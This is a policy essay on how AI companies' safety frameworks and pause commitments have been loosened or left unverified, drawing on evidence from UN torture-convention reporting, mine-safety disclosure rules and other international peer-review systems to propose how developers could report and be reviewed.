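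An exception for coding models might be defensible, but xAI had not written one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the limit had no condition about how people would use the model, and adds that meeting it would have been little evidence of safety. By the plain text of the limit, xAI broke its promise within a week. It almost certainly foresaw the case, since the coding model was almost ready when it published the limit.

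A limit can also shift when its test changes. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes "a modified version of the MASK dataset". Even if the modification improved the test, 50 percent on new questions is a different limit from 50 percent on the old ones, so a promise should specify the version of the test as well as the score.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was about what triggered a requirement for safeguards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the case for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model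 pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards would depend on a trigger that nobody can measure. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so the company could go on indefinitely without finding that the trigger had been met. A promise of this kind needs a default, such as assuming the model has met the trigger until a test shows otherwise.

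Google's trigger was vague in a different way. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. Pressed further, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

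That inference is plausible but unproven. Google could also argue that puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help make a weapon. Still, it is hard to see how a jump of 53 points would not be a "material increase in performance". Google could have avoided the argument by specifying which tests count and how large an increase must be, and by publishing which underlying model each product uses.

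Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy a California law that would soon require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Gallagher complains that the framework is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

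Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company keeps separate documents because it wants the policy to stay focused on the gravest risks, and because laws such as California's define those risks by their own thresholds. That is a fair reason for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the legally binding one should be weaker. As Gallagher says, an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably pass it. A hurried reader could then conclude that Anthropic had kept the stricter promises too. Each developer should state which document a reviewer is to use, and list any promise that appears in only one.

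### How common the defects are

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company finds risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who oversees the work. A company scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 percent for a moderately good treatment and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

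The median score among the twelve companies was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The researchers then combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of those practices already appears in some competitor's document, so a company can't easily dismiss them as impractical. Adopting all of them might still be burdensome, because each company may have made its firmest promises where they were easiest for it to keep.

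The low scores partly reflect a high benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. More important, the study measures text and not conduct, so a company that promises a lot and does little will outscore one that does the reverse. A high score also does not show that a promise will last. Anthropic replaced the top-scoring text, version 2.2 of its policy, in February 2026.

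### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's summary, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic kept this promise through three revisions but dropped it in version 3.0, a complete rewrite issued on 24 February 2026.

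Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy worked when its targets were hard but achievable. One target was to stop users from tricking the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy.

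People at Anthropic understood the policy's next targets to require protecting the company's model weights against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought either would be a mistake while rivals carried on.

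The people judging the models were also under pressure, because a finding that a model had crossed the line could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

The evidence was unclear enough that such pressure could affect how it was judged. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping weapon-makers was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder,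 and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic replaced the promise with three things. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Finally, it has made commitments, including some promises to delay, that depend on what its competitors do.

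None of the following triggers in the current version is measurable. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could automate its own research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" but not necessarily a delay.

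Critics think the rewrite confirms what Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024. Gallagher quotes their warning that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate the cost. She expects the rest of the industry to follow Anthropic's example.

Karnofsky's account also supports a remedy Anthropic did not choose. If staff feel pressure to find that a model is below the threshold, the company can let somebody outside it decide whether the model has crossed. Anthropic instead removed the consequence of crossing. Karnofsky would answer that an outside judge could only have forced the company into a pause that did no good.

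He may be right about that, but the rewrite fails the test that promises not be weakened. Anthropic gave up a promise because it expected that keeping it would mean stopping while others went on. It did so openly, before the promise had forced it to pause, and Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have set a worse example. The openness and timing count in Anthropic's favour on the test that reports be true, but the new text still removes most of the restraint that the old text would have imposed.

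Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It announced this together with its training delay. The company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A short delay that the company chose for itself apparently harms it much less than the open-ended delay Karnofsky feared. But since Anthropic had not promised the pause, it could end it at any time without breaking its word.

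### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Other developers had already loosened their promises. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of the companies' frameworks up to October 2025, looking for provisions that let a company lower its safeguards because a competitor's were weaker. Such provisions also weaken any promise to pause, because the company then has fewer safeguards to put in place before it can continue.

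OpenAI had no such provision in its first framework, in 2023, but added one in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" what it requires of itself. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

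Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no such provision either. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the option to adjust security levels when a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta built the comparison into its thresholds from the start. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide the same attack. Meta's model might then stay below the threshold, because the attack could happen without it.

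In July 2026 a panel of outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more critical. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several of its members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, but the texts that Williams and colleagues quote support at least the claim that the promises became more conditional.

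The companies' argument has some merit. If anyone can already download a model without safeguards, strict safeguards on an equally capable one may prevent little harm. But a company relying on this argument has to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are very hard to establish. Companies struggle to measure how dangerous their own models are, and rivals keep some safeguards secret.

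Small concessions can also add up. If five developers in turn each allow a 5 percent increase over the existing level of risk, total risk rises by about 28 percent (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28), though each can truthfully say it added very little. A reviewer can limit this by making every company measure against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, instead of against its latest competitor.

### The case for loose wording

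A commitment can be specific enough to check and still promise something that current methods may not be able to deliver. In its first policy, Anthropic promised a sixfold safety margin between its tests and the point of danger, so that a model could grow substantially before it became dangerous. In an October 2024 review of its own conduct, it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. A reviewer could have recorded a clear breach, but Anthropic could not have fixed it by behaving better.

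Karnofsky adds that rigid promises can divert effort from more useful work. Anthropic concentrated on preventing model weight theft because its policy emphasised it, and he worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. He also expects staff who find a rule unreasonable to follow its wording but ignore its purpose. A company that cares about safety may therefore do more good under a flexible policy.

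But a careless company can adopt the same flexible policy, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He hopes outsiders will compare what companies publish under such policies and press the weaker ones to improve.

But developers don't need a better theory of AI risk to remove some of the vagueness. They can promise a publication date, a signature or a test log. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic has set itself a date for publishing a policy framework on the speed of AI development, and anyone can check whether it publishes on time.

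Even where the right test is uncertain, the company can write down before each round of testing which result would count as crossing the threshold, and give this to the reviewer. It can still choose a better test for the next model, but it can't change the threshold after seeing the results.

### Rules for changing the text

Flexible promises will need frequent amendment. Anthropic issued four revisions in the five months after version 3.0, and two of them redefined its threshold for automated AI research. In the July revision, it specified that AI tools could be speeding up progress dramatically without crossing the threshold, so long as overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. But the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic's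 remaining promises to delay apply, so a reviewer who skipped the definitions would miss a change in the scope of those promises.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A *notice period* of, say, 30 days would give staff and reviewers time to object while the old policy still applied. But a company that discovers a new danger should tighten its rules the same day, so the notice period should apply only to changes that weaken the policy, meaning any that permit something the old text forbade.

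That definition is deliberately blunt. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, and it brought the safeguards at that level into force the same month. It reasoned that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That reason may be sound, but the company narrowed its promise just before it took effect, and 30 days of debate would have done little harm.

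A *published comparison* of the old and new texts takes almost no effort to produce. Anthropic's log, last updated in May 2026, links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, in which the company dropped its promise to pause. For a complete rewrite, a list of every old promise, showing whether the company kept, changed or dropped it, would be more useful than a marked-up comparison, which would contain pages of crossed-out text that few people would read.

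*Stated reasons* help outsiders tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because it was retreating. Stelling and colleagues say this is hard to do without a record of changes. A capable writer can find a respectable reason for nearly anything, but outsiders can check a published reason against the facts. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main tests from three months to six, it explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late, so readers can judge whether that delay justified doubling the interval.

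*Outside comment* before a change would catch errors early. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic took five weeks to correct them. But consultation is slower, and rivals or campaigners may flood it with objections. A company can also collect comments and change nothing, so it should at least have to answer the main objections in public.

The strongest rule would keep the old text binding for models already in training. A developer would then gain much less from rewriting a promise, because the model that made the promise inconvenient would still be covered by the old version. That also makes it the rule companies are most likely to resist. It could hold a developer to a mistaken test, or to the kind of solitary pause that Karnofsky considers pointless. Because developers keep training models after release, the text would also have to specify a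 starting point, such as the first day of the main training run.

The rule must also leave no gap between the two texts. In February 2025, xAI (2025) issued a draft framework that covered only "future models not currently in development". xAI promised an update within three months but took six. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version. xAI might have been able to say that the draft never applied to Grok 4, because it exempted models already in development.

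Comparisons and reasons take little enough work to require for every amendment. Notice and the protection of old promises are worth the added burden when a company weakens its policy, provided that the board can vote to lift an old promise at once if keeping it would itself create a danger. The board would publish the vote and the evidence the same day. The same rules should cover the tests behind a threshold, because a company could otherwise weaken its commitment by changing the test questions while leaving its limit at 50 percent.

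## Collecting regular reports

Even when a company's promise is well drafted, someone has to check whether the company kept it. The easiest way is to have the company report on itself at regular intervals. Governments that joined the UN Convention against Torture have done this since the late 1980s, despite having strong reasons to hide torture, and political scientists have measured how their conduct changed afterwards.

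### One cycle under the torture convention

A state must file its first report within a year of joining the convention, and then another at least every four years. The reports cover new laws, allegations of torture, investigations and prosecutions, and often details such as prison food and cell size. They go to the Committee against Torture, ten independent experts whom the member states elect.

The Atlas of Torture, an online reference on the convention, describes what happens next. The committee sends the government a list of questions, and the government replies in writing. The government then sends a delegation, which the committee questions in a "constructive dialogue". Afterwards the committee publishes its concluding observations on progress, remaining failings and recommended reforms. Later it asks what the government has done about the recommendations. These are generally thought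 not to be legally binding, and the committee cannot punish a government that ignores them.

The committee can check what the government tells it against shadow reports from campaigners, lawyers' groups and national human rights institutions, which usually send them four weeks before the review. Those who want to influence the list of questions write about three months before the committee adopts it. These deadlines come from *84th session of the Committee against Torture* (2026), a bulletin from the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), which coordinates the groups. Representatives of 25 organisations also briefed the committee in private that spring, before it questioned Gabon, Italy, Pakistan and Tajikistan.

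For example, when Ecuador submitted its 2009 report, a local foundation for victims of violence sent the committee a shadow report. Its description of ill-treatment in places of detention did not match the government's account. In its conclusions the following year, the committee pointed out how far the two versions differed.

Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report. But local groups wrote most about governments that tortured regularly but were not among the most repressive. Under the most repressive governments, they left the reporting to international organisations. Reviewers of AI companies should likewise not take silence from a company's staff as a sign that all is well.

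Many states now use a shorter cycle for reporting to the UN Committee against Torture. The committee sends its questions first, and the state's answers serve as its report (Convention against Torture Initiative, *Reporting to the UN Committee against Torture*, 2021). According to the committee, 96 states had accepted this arrangement by 2018 and four had declined it.

### Do repeated reviews reduce torture?

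For years the best-known evidence on human rights treaties was discouraging. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly four decades in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). After accounting for other influences, she found that countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than expected. She suggested that governments earn credit for signing, which can relieve the pressure on them to change. She also doubted that reporting would help much, since states have little incentive to be thorough and the committees reviewing their reports have few ways to verify them.

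But Hathaway tested the effect of ratifying, so her comparison grouped states that had gone through several reviews with states that had never filed a report. Creamer and Simmons (2019) separated them in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* They followed 154 members of the torture convention from 1988 to 2014, and 53 of those completed at least three full review cycles.

Besides the selection effect, the researchers had to account for changes governments made between reviews. If a government sets up a human rights commission after its first review, the commission makes a second review more likely and may also reduce torture. Holding the commission constant leaves out part of the first review's effect, while ignoring it attributes the commission's effect to the second review.

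Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by weighting. For each state in each year, they estimated the chance of a review from its wealth, population, political system, human rights record and treaty commitments, its neighbours' reporting and its own history of reviews. They then gave extra weight to states whose review, or lack of one, was unlikely. If eight of ten democracies go through review but only two of ten dictatorships do, each reviewed democracy counts as 1.25 states (1 ÷ 0.8) and each reviewed dictatorship as 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), so each kind adds up to ten. The same calculation for the states without a review also gives ten of each. The reviewed and unreviewed groups then have the same mix of governments, as if states had been chosen for review at random.

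The study measured conduct two years after each review, on a scale that covers torture, political killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation. The scale also corrects for monitors becoming stricter over time, which can hide real improvement. AI reviewers will face the same problem, because a company that starts looking harder for incidents will find more of them.

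A single review raised a state's score by 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and not distinguishable in some versions of the analysis. A history of reviews mattered more, with each additional cycle associated with a gain of about 0.235, significant at the 1 percent level.

For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while a new president was purging the leadership of the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 in the year of the Orange Revolution. The gain from one more reporting cycle is therefore about the same as the gain from one good year of reform. That is a respectable gain for writing a report and sending a delegation to Geneva, but it comes slowly, because states report every four years at best. The gain in score also can't be converted into a number of people spared abuse.

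The weighting adjusts only for recorded differences, so Creamer and Simmons tested how large a hidden difference would have to be to undermine the result. The gain is still significant at the 5 percent level if reviewed states would have scored up to 0.1 higher without review, and at the 10 percent level if they would have scored 0.16 higher. They describe 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect, but it is over two-fifths of 0.235.

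I would not call that a wide margin, since 0.1 is about half of what Ukraine gained in a single year.

A justice minister determined to reform might file an overdue report and sack violent officers in the same year, and no dataset measures that determination.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this selection effect. States that never reported started out with better scores than the others, and states that went through reviews overtook them. But a state with a poor record has more room to improve. Repeated review probably helps a little. The study offers much less support for written reports without review, because Creamer and Simmons found that reporting alone did not produce the same results as a long exchange with the committee.

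### From Geneva to the national parliament

In their companion article, Creamer and Simmons look for signs of the four ways they think reporting improves conduct, but do not test whether any of them causes the improvement.

Researchers read every state report under four human rights treaties to see whether officials absorb the standards. Over time, governments mostly became more candid about their failings and more responsive to earlier recommendations from the committees that review the reports. This may mean that officials came to share the committees' values, or only that they learned what the committees wanted to see in a report. There is also evidence of learning, since more states can now collect and analyse the relevant statistics, and of legal development, since regional human rights bodies increasingly draw on the committees' work.

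The evidence on mobilisation is the most concrete. Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries and found that coverage of the convention jumped in the year of a review, exceeding thirty articles in Mexico and Venezuela. Legislators also used the recommendations. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the convention, a point that Chilean groups had raised. By September the president had proposed a law to do so. That bill failed, ten deputies introduced another in 2014, and Chile did not get its law until November 2016. The law left out a clause that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture.

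Chile thus took seven and a half years to carry out most of one recommendation, even with an opposition, a free press and organised victims keeping attention on the subject. A company has no parliament, so its staff, customers and investors would have to do this instead, and get results much faster.

### Missing and empty reports

Many governments never reach the review stage. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 members of the Convention against Torture had never filed a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 members had a later report overdue. Little had changed by May 2026, when 25 first reports and 40 later ones were overdue among 176 members, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026).

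The committee has fallen behind too. It considered 16 reports in the year to May 2024 (UN Committee against Torture, 2024), but only eight in the year to May 2026, when it lost five weeks of meetings because the UN was short of cash. With 52 reports waiting, a government that files today could wait more than six years at that pace, and its report would be badly out of date by the time the committee considered it.

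Reports that do arrive may also contain very little. In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2015) scored every report to the committee for candour. A report could earn two points for admitting gaps in the law, three for admitting failures in practice and one for relevant statistics. Later reports could earn three more for responding to the committee's previous recommendations. Excluding those three points, the average score was 3.3 out of six.

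Democracies were more candid than autocracies, which reported about as often but tended to whitewash their records. Countries that had just become democratic were less likely to report, but those that did were unusually frank. Countries were also more likely to report when others in their region did. If AI developers behave the same way, a prominent company that stops reporting could give its rivals an excuse to stop too.

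The candour scale would be easy to adapt to AI companies and has the advantage of rewarding them for admitting problems. But it does not measure accuracy, so a company could earn points by describing small failings at length while leaving out a large one.

### Two disclosure rules for American companies

Companies differ from states, and the United States has tried forcing companies to disclose information. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a banking law, included two disclosure rules on mining.

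One rule required companies to disclose whether their minerals came from mines in the Congo that armed groups controlled. Creamer and Simmons recount that the early reports were uninformative because companies typically claimed they could not tell who controlled the mines. But some companies began tracing their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free.

The other rule required companies that file with the American stock market regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so the rule only put them in front of investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule. Safety citations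 fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent at the affected mines, relative to the others. Productivity also fell, which suggests the owners spent time and money on safety.

This is stronger evidence than the torture study in one respect, because the law decided which owners had to disclose, so careful owners could not volunteer. Mines report their own injuries, so managers might have hidden some, but inspectors issue the citations.

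The result is also limited evidence about voluntary promises, because those inspectors visit mines regularly and can fine the owner or order miners out of a dangerous area. The companies were therefore publishing figures that somebody with legal powers had already checked. Without such inspectors, an AI developer's report may look more like the early ones on Congolese minerals.

### What AI developers disclose

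Nobody collected reports on the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct such reports from company documents available by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signers on each. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

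The average score was about 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing, which would be another selection effect.

Companies did worst on securing their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17.)

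A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no published evidence that a company guards its weights, not that the weights are unguarded. They scored disclosure because outsiders cannot see the conduct itself, and because a company can then control its own score by deciding what to publish. They ignored leaks and press reports for the same reason. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, so a company could fulfill the other seven without publishing any evidence and still score badly on them.

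The scores can also be too generous. The average for marking AI-made sound and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither received the points automatically. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76 percent of them, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if both had scored at random. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

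Since then developers have begun to report in several formats. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a common questionnaire on how developers follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare, but it does not verify them.

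Most large developers also publish a model card or a longer "system card" when they release a model. These contain far more test results than the questionnaire, but each developer chooses what to include and when to publish. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

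Anthropic introduced risk reports with its rewritten policy of February 2026 and committed to publishing one every three to six months. In each report, the company is meant to explain how its models' abilities, the possible dangers and its safeguards fit together, and to assess the remaining risk. This is more useful to a reviewer than a list of scores, but it is still Anthropic's assessment of itself.

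| Report | When it is due | Who decides the contents | Who questions the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention | At least every four years | Committee, through its questions | Expert committee |
| Hiroshima Process | Yearly | OECD questionnaire | Nobody |
| Model card | Around a release | Developer | Nobody, as a rule |
| Anthropic risk report | Every three to six months | Developer | Outside reviewers, in some cases |

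METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the six Seoul signers that still had no safety framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting those two, 40 percent of the signers had not done what they promised. By comparison, 15 percent of the torture convention's members had not submitted a first report, though there had been thirty years to collect those reports.

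### Template or free text

A developer that reports in free text can write mostly about its successes. A fixed template prevents that, but it goes out of date as new dangers appear, and companies soon learn to fill it with stock phrases. The torture committee's shorter cycle is a sensible compromise because the reviewers write questions for each state after hearing from outsiders.

An AI report could begin with a one-page table in the same format for every company. For each promise, the table would give the exact wording and any change to it since the last report, the model and version, the date of the test, the result, the threshold and the name of the person responsible. The company would then answer perhaps ten questions the reviewers had written for it. For example, a developer that had just narrowed its definition of a dangerous capability would have to say which of its models the old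 definition would have covered.

The table should include a question that Wang and colleagues consider important: what did the company do differently because of the promise? Companies will be tempted to exaggerate, but if they have to name a test they added or a release they delayed, reviewers can check the claim.

### Calendar dates or release triggers

The torture convention's four-year reporting cycle is too slow for AI. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. At that rate, it would release about sixteen models between reports.

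Even a yearly report would often come too late. If it were due each January, the public would wait eleven months to read about a model released in February. Reports tied to releases avoid this delay, but people can dispute what counts as a release, as they did when Google updated Deep Think. These reports also leave out models that a company uses only internally, and they don't cover security between launches.

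Developers should therefore report both at each release and on a fixed schedule. The one-page table would be due before customers can use a new or updated model. A fuller report would be due every six months, even if the company had released nothing, and would cover internal models, security and progress on earlier recommendations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

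The drawback is that reviewers would have a lot to read. If nine developers each released four models a year, reviewers would receive 36 short reports and 18 long ones. The torture committee completed eight reviews in its last reporting year. Reviewers would have to check most of the tables quickly, examine a few closely and question developers only about the six-monthly reports. Developers that already report to California, the European Union and the OECD will complain of duplication, with some justification, so the scheme should accept any existing document that contains the required facts.

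### What a company may withhold

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and the full results of a biological weapons test could help a terrorist. But companies can usually disclose more than they do. Wang and colleagues found that for each of their three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published evidence. Anthropic, for example, had published evidence on its programme against insider threats.

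The Seoul text lets companies judge what to withhold because of risk or commercial sensitivity. A narrower rule would always require a company to publish that it ran the test, when it did so, on which version, and whether the result crossed the threshold. These facts would not help an attacker much. The company could redact other details from the public report if it marked and explained each redaction and showed the reviewers the full text. California's law already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as security allows, and to keep the original for five years.

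A company might still send no report. The UN Committee against Torture has warned governments with overdue reports that its rules allow it to review them without one, using whatever information is available, including from sources outside the UN. AI reviewers should adopt the same rule and announce it in advance. A developer that missed the deadline would then face a review based on its critics' evidence, without having given its own account.

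## Choosing who reviews: experts, governments or rival companies

Someone has to read each company's report and question the company about it. A biologist who has spent a career on dangerous pathogens could spot a weak test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but may never have seen how an AI developer runs one. An engineer from a rival company has seen many such tests, but would also benefit from learning what the company plans to release. A government official may have secret intelligence about who wants such weapons, but may also answer to a minister who wants the same company to build a data centre.

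| Reviewer | What they know | What they want | Whom they fear to offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | The danger, but less about the company | A good name among specialists | Whoever reappoints them |
| Governments | Law and sometimes secret intelligence | Good relations, and gentle treatment at their own review | Allies and investors |
| Rival companies | The business and its tricks | A respectable industry, and an edge over the rival | The companies that will review them next |
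| Hired certifiers | How to check procedures | The next contract | The client |

States have tried the first two for decades, and industries the last two.

### Governments reviewing governments

Since 2008, the members of the United Nations have reviewed one another's human rights records through the Universal Periodic Review. About every five years, each government submits a report, and UN staff add a digest of UN bodies' findings and a summary of shadow reports. The government then takes questions for three and a half hours in Geneva, where any other state can speak for a minute or two and make recommendations. Afterwards, the government announces which recommendations it supports and merely "notes" the rest.

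This had produced 64,164 recommendations by 2021, or more than 330 for each UN member, according to Haglund, Hillebrecht and Read's *International Human Rights Recommendations at Home*. Many call for very little. The political scientist Edward McMahon graded early recommendations by the action they called for and found that only about a third called for something specific. A government told to "continue its efforts" against domestic violence can comply without doing anything new.

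In *The Relational Politics of Shame*, Terman and Voeten (2018) found that governments made milder recommendations to their strategic partners than to other states. Terman and Byun (2022) found that governments tend to raise the most sensitive issues with adversaries and safer ones with friends. But Terman and Voeten also found that a government is more likely to accept a criticism when it comes from a partner, although accepting a recommendation requires no immediate action.

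The review's main achievement may be that governments take part. Every government faces the same procedure, so none can easily complain of being singled out, and for years nearly all of them attended. But attendance depends on goodwill, and the United States stayed away from its review in November 2025.

### Experts first, politics second

At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, government reports go first to the Committee of Experts, a group of twenty jurists set up in 1926. Governments report every three years on the most important labour conventions they have joined and every six years on most others. Trade unions and employers can submit their own comments.

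The experts work mainly in writing and in private. If a government's report doesn't satisfy them, they usually begin with a "direct request" for more information. For serious or persistent failures they publish an "observation". Each June a much larger committee of governments, employers and unions picks about two dozen cases and questions those governments in public. Because the experts have already established most of the facts, the committee can concentrate on putting pressure on the governments.

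Since 1964, the ILO's experts have also recorded each case in which a government changed its law or practice after their comments, and the total is around 3,000. The experts themselves decide which cases to include, though, and some governments would have made the change anyway.

Adding interested parties to a review can stall it. In 2012 the employers' representatives objected to the experts' long-held view that one of the conventions protects the right to strike. The larger committee could not agree on a list of cases, so it examined none that year. Expert committees are vulnerable in how their members are chosen. Governments nominate and elect the members of UN committees such as the Committee against Torture, and have sometimes chosen serving diplomats.

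### Which recommendations governments act on

Haglund and colleagues followed 2,559 recommendations on violence against women and women's economic rights, made to 47 European states between 2007 and 2016. The recommendations came from the Universal Periodic Review, the expert committee for the UN convention on women's rights, and the process for following up European Court of Human Rights judgments. Trained students looked up what each government had done about each recommendation by its next review.

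Governments complied fully with 1,005 of the recommendations, or 39 percent, and took no action on 788, or 31 percent. They complied fully with precise recommendations less often than with vague ones. The correlation between precision and full compliance was only moderate, at −0.34 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, but the correlations with a country's wealth and with how democratic it is were both below 0.06.

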